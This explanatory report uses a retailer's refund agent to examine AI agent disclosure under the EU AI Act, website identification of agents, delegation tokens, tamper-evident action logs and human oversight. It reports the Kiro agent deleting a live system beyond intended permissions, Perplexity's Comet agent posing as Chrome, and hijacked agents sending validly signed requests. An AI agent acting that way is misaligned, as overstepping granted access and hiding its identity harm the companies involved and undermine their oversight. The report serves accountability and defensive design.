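The clerk's review could cause more trouble because the guidelines don't specify how much review is required. An email needs no label if the clerk "properly reviewed" it and is the customer's main contact, but the mere possibility of review doesn't count. A clerk who releases 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the retailer might find it hard to show that the messages were the clerk's and not the agent's.

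A customer who hears of the refusal by phone gets no notice under Article 50(1), because she never interacts with the agent. Unless data protection law entitles her to information, she may never learn that an agent decided her case.

The Commission also expects agents to disclose that they are AI to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation, including when the agent relies on another AI system's output. For example, if a clerk must approve a 300-euro refund and a second AI system judged the photograph of the damage, the clerk should know this before approving. However, the guidelines separately treat it as obvious that internal assistants for trained, AI-literate staff are AI, so a vendor might claim that the clerk needs no notice.

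Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. This finding came seven months before the duty began to apply, so it indicates how much vendors had to change but doesn't measure how many now break the law.

### Marking the text itself

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing, such as a tool that only corrects a clerk's spelling, systems that don't substantially alter what the user put in, and systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. None of these exemptions covers a refund agent that writes whole emails, so its provider must mark them.

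Customers learn nothing from a mark that only software can read, so the European Commission does not accept it as a substitute for the notice under Article 50(1), and the vendor needs both. Short emails are also hard to mark. Hidden data attached to a file is lost when someone copies the text, and a watermark that works by slightly favoring certain words needs far more text than a message such as "We have refunded 39 euros." The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so it is unclear what a vendor must do to mark a three-line message.

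The voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content offers some help with marking. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) dates the code to 10 June 2026 and says the guidelines complement it. The code concerns generated content, so a vendor that follows it still has to decide how its agent introduces itself to a customer or to a clerk at the carrier.

### What a website can tell about its visitor

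Article 50 of the EU AI Act protects natural persons, so a parcel carrier can't invoke it merely because an agent looked up a parcel on its site. The European Commission expressly excludes calls between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. Whether the carrier learns that an agent is acting therefore depends on how the vendor built the agent.

Websites identify a visitor mainly by its internet address and its user-agent string, a line of text that names the visiting software. A developer can write anything in the string, including the name of a popular browser. The address is harder to fake, and a site can compare it with a list that the agent's provider publishes. This check works for an agent running on the provider's servers but not for one running in a browser on a user's laptop, because that agent uses the user's home connection.

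Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers and IP address ranges. Six products looked like ordinary browsers to the sites they visited. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

Poor identification can hurt the agent's user as well as the website. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security concerns and deliberate bans among the reasons for blocking agents, along with cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk. If the retailer's agent checks several hundred parcels a day, the carrier's filters could easily misclassify it as a scraper, and the refunds that depend on those checks would stall. The safest solution is for the retailer to ask the carrier for permission and a proper data connection.

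### Why robots.txt fits crawlers better

The robots.txt file dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols, standardised it in 2022 as RFC 9309. A search engine's crawler fetches the file first, finds the rules for its name and skips the paths listed there. According to the standard, these rules are not access control, and no technical barrier stops a crawler from ignoring them.

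This suits crawlers because their operators choose which sites they visit and they return to the same site for thousands of pages. An operator that ignores the file risks its reputation with every site owner. By contrast, the retailer's agent visits a single page because a customer's kettle is missing.

Robots.txt also can't allow one action on a page while blocking another, because its rules apply to paths. A parcel carrier, for example, may be happy for software to look up a parcel but not to redirect it to a new address. If both functions are on the same page, robots.txt can't make that distinction. A developer can also argue that software following one person's instructions isn't a crawler, so the rules don't apply to it.

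In August 2025, Amazon added restrictions on bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt file, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, which notes that such instructions are only advisory.

### Signed web requests

A signature gives a site better evidence than a name that anyone can type. The IETF published the general method, HTTP Message Signatures, as RFC 9421 in February 2024. For the retailer's agent it would work like this:

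1. The vendor creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own web domain.
2. When the agent contacts the carrier, the vendor's software selects the parts of the request to protect, such as the carrier's domain name. It adds the time, an expiry time and a label for the key, and writes all of this out in a fixed format.
3. The software signs that text with the private key. It adds two fields to the request, one listing the protected parts and one containing the signature.
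4. The carrier's server fetches the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a protected part or used a different key.

A successful check proves that somebody holding the vendor's private key signed those parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the retailer authorised the action or that the agent will behave well. An agent hijacked by hidden instructions on a web page still sends requests with valid signatures. The signature also doesn't protect parts of the request that the vendor didn't sign. If it covers only the domain name, an intermediary could change the delivery address in the form and the check would still succeed. A fraudster can also register a domain and publish a key there, so the carrier still has to decide which domains it trusts.

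The signature also creates a problem for the retailer because it identifies the vendor, and hundreds of companies may use the same platform and key. If one of them floods the carrier with requests and the carrier blocks the key, the retailer loses access too. Signatures are even harder to use for agents that run on a user's own computer, because the private key would have to be stored there and the user could extract it.

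RFC 9421 is a finished standard, but it does not specify how a site should find and trust a key. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to address this for bots and agents. Its drafts describe a directory of keys on the provider's domain and a field in the request that points to it. OpenAI and Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, began using the approach while it was still a draft. It is unclear whether the group had finished a standard by December 2026. A retailer whose vendor advertises support for Web Bot Auth should therefore ask which version the vendor supports and which sites accept it.

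### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute about undisclosed agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity that includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. The browser runs on the user's computer and is logged in to her Amazon account.

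Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the letter did not rule out allowing an agent that identified itself. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), however, Amazon's terms also confine agents to the public parts of the site, so an agent that identified itself could apparently have compared prices but not bought anything from a user's account.

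Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the "same permissions" as the user. The TechCrunch article *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* takes this to imply that the agent doesn't have to identify itself. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since shops don't ask whether a customer uses a password manager. Amazon countered that an agent does much more than a browser that passively displays pages, and that Perplexity had itself compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

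Perplexity's argument supports letting users send agents to Amazon more strongly than it supports letting those agents go unidentified. A lawyer may have all of her client's powers and still have to say whom she represents. Similarly, a user could be entitled to send an agent to Amazon even if Amazon has a right to know that the visitor is an agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, but the courts have so far dealt mostly with a separate question, whether Perplexity broke computer crime law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that a district court ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to stop Comet's purchases on Amazon. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August.

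The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct.

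Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That appears to be the latest ruling. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

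The August ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman notes that Amazon might now pursue those users. No court has decided whether Comet has to identify itself.

The case offers the retailer little reassurance. The retailer's agent runs on the vendor's servers, not on a shopper's laptop, so even an American court might decide that the vendor or the retailer is accessing the carrier's site. In Europe, the carrier's terms of use are a better guide than the case to what the agent may do on the site.

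### The price of identification

Websites have practical reasons to recognise agents. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it has to filter out ad views by agents before billing advertisers, who pay only for human views. Sites also need to detect attacks, and an honest label makes it easier to contact the company behind a malfunctioning agent.

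But a label also makes an agent easy to block. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, complaining that it didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that such services should respect a company's decision on "whether or not to participate". On that view, a site may refuse even an agent that identifies itself.

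*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse. Amazon, by contrast, plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026). If most large sites followed Amazon, a provider that labelled its agent truthfully would lose customers to one whose agent looked like the Chrome browser.

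Competition makes Amazon's motives harder to judge. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) summarises Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertising. Amazon earned 17.7 billion dollars from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and advertising has little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product. Amazon was also testing "Buy For Me", a feature that makes purchases on other companies' websites. Perplexity has a commercial interest too, because its product, Comet, becomes more valuable with every site that must admit it. A duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if another rule stopped large platforms from blocking an agent merely because it competes with their own.

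The effect on privacy depends on what the label contains. A signature that names only the provider reveals little about the user. A permanent number for each person's agent would let websites link that person's visits, like a tracking cookie that can't be deleted. Naming the person behind the agent, as the Commission asks in its guidelines, reveals the most. Someone whose agent asks five clinics for the price of an HIV test may not want them to know her name. Some technical tools can reduce this exposure. For example, Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, lets a website check that a trusted issuer has vouched for a visitor without learning who the visitor is. But that anonymity makes it harder to find the person responsible after something goes wrong.

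The balance is simpler for the retailer, because a company that sends an agent to a supplier's website has little claim to anonymity. The retailer should let the agent identify itself and accept that some sites will refuse the agent.

### Registers and IDs for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier, and people dealing with it could look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 while also knowing about other 747s. They think IDs are most warranted where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people, and the refund agent does both.

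A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that EU Digital Identity Wallets, and the proposed European Business Wallets for companies, could hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity and authorisations. The carrier could then check that the agent acts for the retailer, which the vendor's signature alone doesn't show. The guidelines mention this as one way to disclose an agent's identity, "to the extent feasible", but don't require it.

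A public register would go further by listing every approved agent or its provider. The EU's database of high-risk systems couldn't do this job, because it lists systems rather than the running copies that visit websites, and it doesn't include the refund agent. Someone would also need to check the register's entries and remove false ones. Number plates work partly because the police can stop a car without them, but a website can turn away an unregistered agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent, and six of the products in the index looked like ordinary browsers. People who run open-source agents at home could easily avoid registering, while small vendors would have to pay to register.

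IDs without a central register seem more promising, because a carrier and a retailer can agree on them without waiting for every other company to join. The retailer could start by putting a case number and a contact address at the bottom of each email it sends. A customer could then reach a clerk who can look up what the agent did, provided that somebody kept a record.

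## Recording what an agent did and on whose authority

When a customer disputes a refund, the retailer's investigator needs to know what the agent did and who allowed it. Suppose the refund agent and eleven clerks all use one account, called "support", to reach the payment system. If the system records that "support" paid 39 euros at 10:42, the investigator can't tell which of the twelve made the payment. If the agent uses one clerk's personal account instead, the record is worse, because it names a clerk who may not have been involved.

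*Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST security specialists, warns that people routinely give agents their own passwords, at home and at work, and that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action. If a clerk shares a password with an agent and the account then pays a fraudulent refund, the clerk can blame the agent, and nobody can show otherwise. The agent also gains access to everything the clerk can reach. According to Enterprise Security Tech's account of government guidance on agents, a hijacked agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or change contracts while its entries in the audit log look legitimate.

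### Amazon's Kiro incident

In December 2025, Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a live system that customers use to examine their cloud costs, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times article (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). They said engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they didn't.

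Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon says the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Even the press account concerns a single system, so Gardhouse and Oueslati's description of a "regional outage" is too broad.

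The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident, which employees linked to another Amazon tool. Amazon told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the event affected only internal systems, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

In both accounts of the December event, an agent used wider permissions than anyone had intended. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible and Kiro's output triggered it, so "user error" and "AI error" each describe only part of the cause. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody approved the deletion itself. Amazon's statement about Kiro's default setting doesn't establish whether Kiro asked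 for authorisation this time. Logs that separated Kiro's commands and any approvals from the engineer's own commands could settle this, but neither account mentions whether Amazon had them. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, but The Stack points out that it didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

### Giving the agent its own identity

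NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued joint guidance on agents with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys and certificates, according to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

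A separate name is of little use if the agent proves its identity with a permanent key. An API key, a long password for software, works for anyone who holds it, and NIST notes that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief can use a stolen key until it expires, which may be a year, while short-lived tokens expire within minutes. A technique called proof of possession also makes a stolen token useless unless the thief has the agent's private key.

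The token can also name both the agent and the person behind it. OAuth, the most widely used standard for granting software limited access, has had a format for this since 2020, in an extension called Token Exchange (RFC 8693). It separates impersonation, in which the software becomes indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, in which the software keeps its own name and the token also records whom it acts for. For a 39-euro refund, delegation could work like this:

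1. The agent proves its identity to the retailer's authorisation server with a certificate that expires within the hour. SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying software, can issue such certificates automatically.
2. The agent requests permission to refund order 7714. The server checks the retailer's rule, which allows refunds of up to 200 euros on orders with an open case.
3. The server signs a token that names the customer service manager as the person behind the action and the refund agent as the actor. The token permits one refund of up to 39 euros on that order within the next five minutes.
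4. The payment system checks the signature, the time and the limits. It pays the refund, records the token's number and refuses any second attempt to use it.

In step 3, the retailer has to name the person who authorized the refund, which here is the manager who approved the rule for small refunds. The customer asked for the refund, but she has no authority over the retailer's money. Naming whichever clerk was on duty would be false, because no clerk saw the case. For a 300-euro refund, the retailer would name the clerk who approved that payment.

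A refund made with a valid token could still be wrong, because the token shows only that the agent had permission. Narrow permissions are easier to write for refunds than for programming, where an engineer may not know in advance which files or systems the agent will need. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may pursue its goal in an unexpected way and delete whole datasets in the process.

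### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, NIST asked the public whether existing identity standards could be used to record what an agent did and on whose authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a laboratory demonstration that would use commercial products and reuse six existing specifications. It is one of several NIST projects on agents that Pillsbury describes.

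| Specification | What it could do for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| MCP | Connect it to the order database and other tools |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that grant limited access |
| OpenID Connect | Tell other systems which user is involved |
| SPIFFE and its software, SPIRE | Give the running agent a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove its accounts across systems |
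| NGAC | Apply detailed access rules that can change after an event |

Reuse makes sense because many companies already run OAuth and know how to maintain it. But NIST's questions at the front of the paper cover the hardest parts of the problem: how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation. A concept paper is meant to ask such questions, but they show that most of the investigator's question about authority had no agreed answer.

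The first phase would also exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the refund agent's access to the retailer's own payment system, but it would not help the parcel carrier deal with an unfamiliar agent that visits its website.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked for logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. Pindrop, a security company, proposed a record linking the person's authorisation, the policy that limits the agent, and the agent's later actions. This record is close to what the retailer's investigator needs.

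NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of AI). The notice for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November 2026 still described the demonstration as "planned". A retailer can use the list of specifications today, but there is no NIST-tested design for it to copy yet.

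### One disputed refund in two logs

In this fictional case, a customer complains on 20 November that the refund for her broken kettle never arrived. The table compares a complete action log with an ordinary application log, the kind engineers use to find software faults.

| Field | Complete action log | Ordinary application log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 3 November, 10:42:07 | 3 November, 10:42:07 |
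| Case | Case 58213, with a number linking all its steps | Not recorded |
| Who acted | Refund agent, configuration 31, and the model version | Account "support" |
| On whose authority | Rule 7 on small refunds, approved by the customer service manager on 1 September | Not recorded |
| Permission | One refund on order 7714, up to 39 euros, valid until 10:47 | Not recorded |
| What started it | The customer's chat message of 10:31 | Not recorded |
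| Data used | Order record, returns policy version 12, an email received at 10:40 | Not recorded |
| Tool request | Refund 39 euros to the bank account ending in 402 | Refund 39 euros on order 7714 |
| Human approval | None, because rule 7 doesn't require it | Not recorded |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference 6630 | Accepted |

The investigator starts with the tool request, which sent the refund to a bank account even though the customer had paid by card. The "data used" field leads to a 10:40 email that quoted the order number and asked for the money to go to a new account. The email came from an address that doesn't appear on the order. The permission field shows that the token limited the amount and the order but not the destination, and rule 7 doesn't limit the destination either.

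So the agent stayed within its permission, and the weakness was in a rule the manager had approved. The retailer can pay the customer, restrict refunds to the original payment method, and search the log for other refunds to accounts that first appeared in an email.

The investigator learns from the application log that the payment system accepted a 39-euro refund on order 7714. He would probably tell the customer that she had been paid. He can't tell whether a clerk or the agent made the payment, where the money went, who supplied the account number, which rule applied, or whether the agent's configuration has changed since. The bank and the mail server have records of some of these facts, but he would have to know that he needed them and then match them by time.

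Even the complete log doesn't show why the model treated the email as the customer's. The model's written reasoning isn't a sufficient record of this either, because it can omit or misstate what led to the output.

The joint guidance that CISA published covers more than this table does. According to TechInformed, it tells operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes to identities and privileges. The retailer's log should also record changes to privileges. If somebody raised the agent's limit from 200 to 2,000 euros for one afternoon, an investigator who saw only the refunds would miss the change to the limit, which is the most important event.

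### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires none of these fields for the refund agent, because its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. The GDPR still gives the retailer some reason to keep records, since a controller must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully.

The duties will apply to the applicant-ranking agent from December 2027.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
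| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | Six months |

Both companies must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 18 requires a provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an authority that investigates a ranking from two years earlier might find a full description of the system but no record of what it did.

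The Act requires the logs to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

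For a ranking agent, the Act therefore doesn't specify whether the log must record the tool, the data consulted, the model version, the permission or the person who granted it. Under the Act's wording, a provider could reasonably argue that the time, the applicant's number and her final rank are enough, and an authority could reasonably reply that nobody can identify a risk of discrimination without knowing which web pages the agent read about her.

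Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise Article 14, on human oversight, for focusing on people's attention and neglecting infrastructure such as automated logging. Article 12 does require automated logging, so their criticism applies better to the lack of detail in that requirement.

The words "under its control" make the retention duties harder to apply on a rented platform. The retailer would have both duties, as provider and deployer of a ranking agent built on the vendor's general platform, but the logs may be on the vendor's servers. The retailer could argue that it doesn't control them, and the vendor could argue that it is neither provider nor deployer. A court might hold that a contractual right to download the logs amounts to control. The retailer can avoid the dispute by having the vendor send it the logs every day.

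Technical standards should eventually supply the missing fields. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and Nannini and colleagues list ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, as supporting it. The international standard adds common requirements for recording events and an information model, a shared description of what event records contain and how they relate. That would make it easier for an auditor to compare logs from two vendors. But the standard covers AI systems in general, and it was still a draft when Nannini and colleagues reviewed it in January 2026. Even if a vendor follows it, the retailer should check whether the records include the agent's permission and the source of its authority.

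### What MCP adds to the record

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, so the protocol could have been a convenient place to standardise the action log. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, IAPP, 30 September 2026) argues that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. According to the article, MCP's access control has improved, because an optional extension now lets a company decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, through the identity service it already uses for staff.

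The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports the criticism of logging. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, the maintainers have deprecated the Logging feature. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new products shouldn't adopt it. The maintainers recommend using OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for monitoring software, or a program's ordinary error output. The old feature was never an action log, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. The Agentic AI Foundation describes it as log messages that a tool's server sends to the client, the software that calls the tool.

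The criticism needs qualifying for tracing, because the specification now fixes the names of three fields for trace information, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One of them, "traceparent", carries a number for the whole task and a number for the step that made the call. If the agent, the order database and the payment system all pass this information on, an engineer can see the whole case as one tree of steps. But the specification's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes this among the minor changes, as a documented convention. The convention makes tracing compatible between products but doesn't guarantee that any product will do it. Companies also often keep only a sample of traces to save money, and the disputed refund may not be in the sample.

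The three trace fields show which step led to which, but none is reserved for the name of the person who authorised the action. A company could add that name to "baggage", the field for extra details, but MCP doesn't require this, and the entry wouldn't prove that the person had agreed. Each MCP request also carries the name and version of the client software, for example "my-app 1.0". The developer sets both, so they don't prove which agent made the call or for whom.

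Other changes in the July version both help and hinder investigators. Every request sent over the web must now name the tool in its header, so a retailer could route all calls through a gateway and count them without opening their contents. To produce a useful log, the gateway must also read the body, which still holds the amount and order number. The maintainers also removed the session number that linked a client's calls, so investigators must now link them using trace fields or the retailer's own case numbers.

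Linking log entries matters when a client retries a request. If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client must send the request again under a new number. Suppose the payment system paid a 39-euro refund just before the connection failed. The log would contain two refund requests with different numbers, and only a shared case or trace number would show that they came from one decision. The payment system needs the same information to avoid paying twice.

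Products differ in how much they show of what an agent did. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products in their index provided detailed traces of the agent's actions, along with visible reasoning. Another 6 showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed tool traces. Twelve products offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached their usage limit. For many business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. The index covers only public information from the end of 2025. Its figures may also overstate how useful some products' records are, since a trace shown during a task can't be checked later if the vendor has deleted it.

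### Making changes to the log detectable

Outsiders can trust a log only if the people it might embarrass can't secretly change it. Ordinary incident documents lack this protection. Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document on a "trend of incidents" that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the document. The deletion may have been justified, and Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. Without the underlying records, outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected an error or concealed AI's role.

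A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The logging software calculates a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody later changes the account number in entry 500, the entry's code no longer matches the one stored with it, and entry 501 no longer fits either. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every code from entry 500 onwards. To guard against that, the retailer can send the latest code to an outside party every hour. Rewriting an earlier entry would then contradict a code that the outside party already holds.

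The chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so it can't show that an entry is true or that the log is complete. The agent therefore shouldn't write its own log. The scaffolding can record each tool request, and the payment system can keep a separate record of what it paid. If the scaffolding's log has 611 refunds for the day and the payment system has 612, the retailer can look for the refund missing from the scaffolding's log. TechInformed reports that the joint guidance similarly recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

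The agent should also be unable to delete the log. Amazon's employees described their tools as having an engineer's full permissions. An agent with those permissions could erase the records along with the environment if both were stored in the same place. The guidance recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

### Chains that cross companies

The retailer can control its own records fairly well, but some refunds depend on other companies. For example, the refund agent might request confirmation from the carrier's claims agent that a parcel was damaged, and the claims agent might then request the driver's photograph from a subcontractor's system. In this delegation chain, each company sees only its own step and the one next to it.

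Ideally, each step should carry less authority than the one before. The manager's rule allows refunds of up to 200 euros, the refund agent receives permission for one refund of 39 euros, and the carrier's agent should receive permission only to look up that parcel. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, for passing on the original authorisation and narrowing it along the chain. But the specification is meant for systems within one trusted domain, such as a single company's network, so the carrier has no obvious reason to trust a token that the retailer's server signed.

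OAuth's Token Exchange format can list earlier actors in a chain, which would help an investigator. But the standard requires the receiving system to base its access decision only on the person behind the request and the current actor, so a suspicious earlier actor wouldn't stop the action by itself. Signing web requests doesn't solve this either, because when a retailer rents its agent platform, the signature identifies the platform's vendor.

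Trace numbers can pass between companies more easily because they grant no access. But the carrier may replace an incoming number with its own, and if it doesn't record the two together, the trace can't be followed past that point.

Regular partners can arrange most of this by contract. The retailer and the carrier could agree to store each other's case numbers, keep logs for the same period and answer queries within a few days. If the retailer keeps its records for two years but the carrier keeps its own for only six months, the carrier's record of an exchange will be missing from the seventh month. For a website that the agent visits once, there will be no contract, and the retailer will have only its own record of the exchange.

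### Personal data and storage costs

A log that can settle the kettle dispute contains a customer's name, messages and purchases, and perhaps her bank details. The GDPR allows the retailer to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. But the joint guidance advises monitoring every prompt and every use of memory, which would lead the retailer to keep more. The log also records which clerk approved what, so a manager could use it to measure how fast each clerk works.

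The retailer can reduce the conflict by storing less in the log. The entry can refer to the customer's email by number and leave the text in the mail system, where fewer people can read it. But if the mail system deletes messages after three months, nobody can look up the email after that. A hash of the email in the log would still let the retailer check whether a copy the customer produces later matches the original. Hashing works badly for short data such as account numbers, because somebody can hash every possible number until one matches. For account numbers, the log can store just the last three digits, which are enough for most investigations.

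Deleting an old entry also breaks the hash chain. One solution is to encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and calculate the chain from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the retailer destroys the key, which makes the details unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

How long to keep the entries depends on the disputes in which they may be needed. Under EU consumer law, a seller is generally liable for faults that appear within two years of delivery, so the AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for refunds even if it applied. The retailer could keep brief details, such as the amount, rule, configuration and result, for the whole claims period, and delete full messages much sooner unless a dispute is open.

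Storage costs are unlikely to prevent a company from keeping these records. If each of the retailer's 20,000 monthly cases takes ten steps and each step produces 20 kilobytes of text, the log grows by 4 gigabytes a month. Storing six months of logs, or 24 gigabytes, costs less than a dollar a month at a typical cloud price of two or three cents per gigabyte. Adding a 3-megabyte photograph of the damage to every case would raise the total to 384 gigabytes and the cost to roughly ten dollars a month. Services that make logs searchable cost much more than plain storage, and an agent that takes a screenshot at every step produces far more data. For the refund agent, staff time is the larger expense, because somebody has to connect the vendor's logs with the payment system's and check every few months that an investigator can still follow a case from the complaint to the payment.

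## Overseeing a running agent and noticing when it changes

An action log helps the retailer work out what went wrong after a customer complains. While the agent is running, somebody also has to catch its worst mistakes, stop it if necessary and notice when it starts to behave differently. The AI Act will make this supervision compulsory for the ranking agent, but the retailer mostly decides how much to pay for with the refund agent.

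### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For the ranking agent, the vendor might add a screen that holds rejection emails and instruct the retailer to have a recruiter check a sample of the rankings.

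The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to override or reverse a result and halt the system in a safe state.

Article 14 qualifies this list with "as appropriate and proportionate" and gives a number in only one case. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control. For a ranking agent, the Act doesn't specify how many people must review the rankings, what share they must check or how many errors they must catch.

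Nannini and colleagues conclude that Article 14 doesn't always require approval before a decision. On their reading, the provider's risk assessment determines when a person must step in, and checking an action afterwards isn't enough if it is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. This reading fits the article's wording, but it leaves a lot to the provider's opinion of what is reversible. For example, vendors may disagree about whether an apology corrects a wrong rejection email once the interviews are over.

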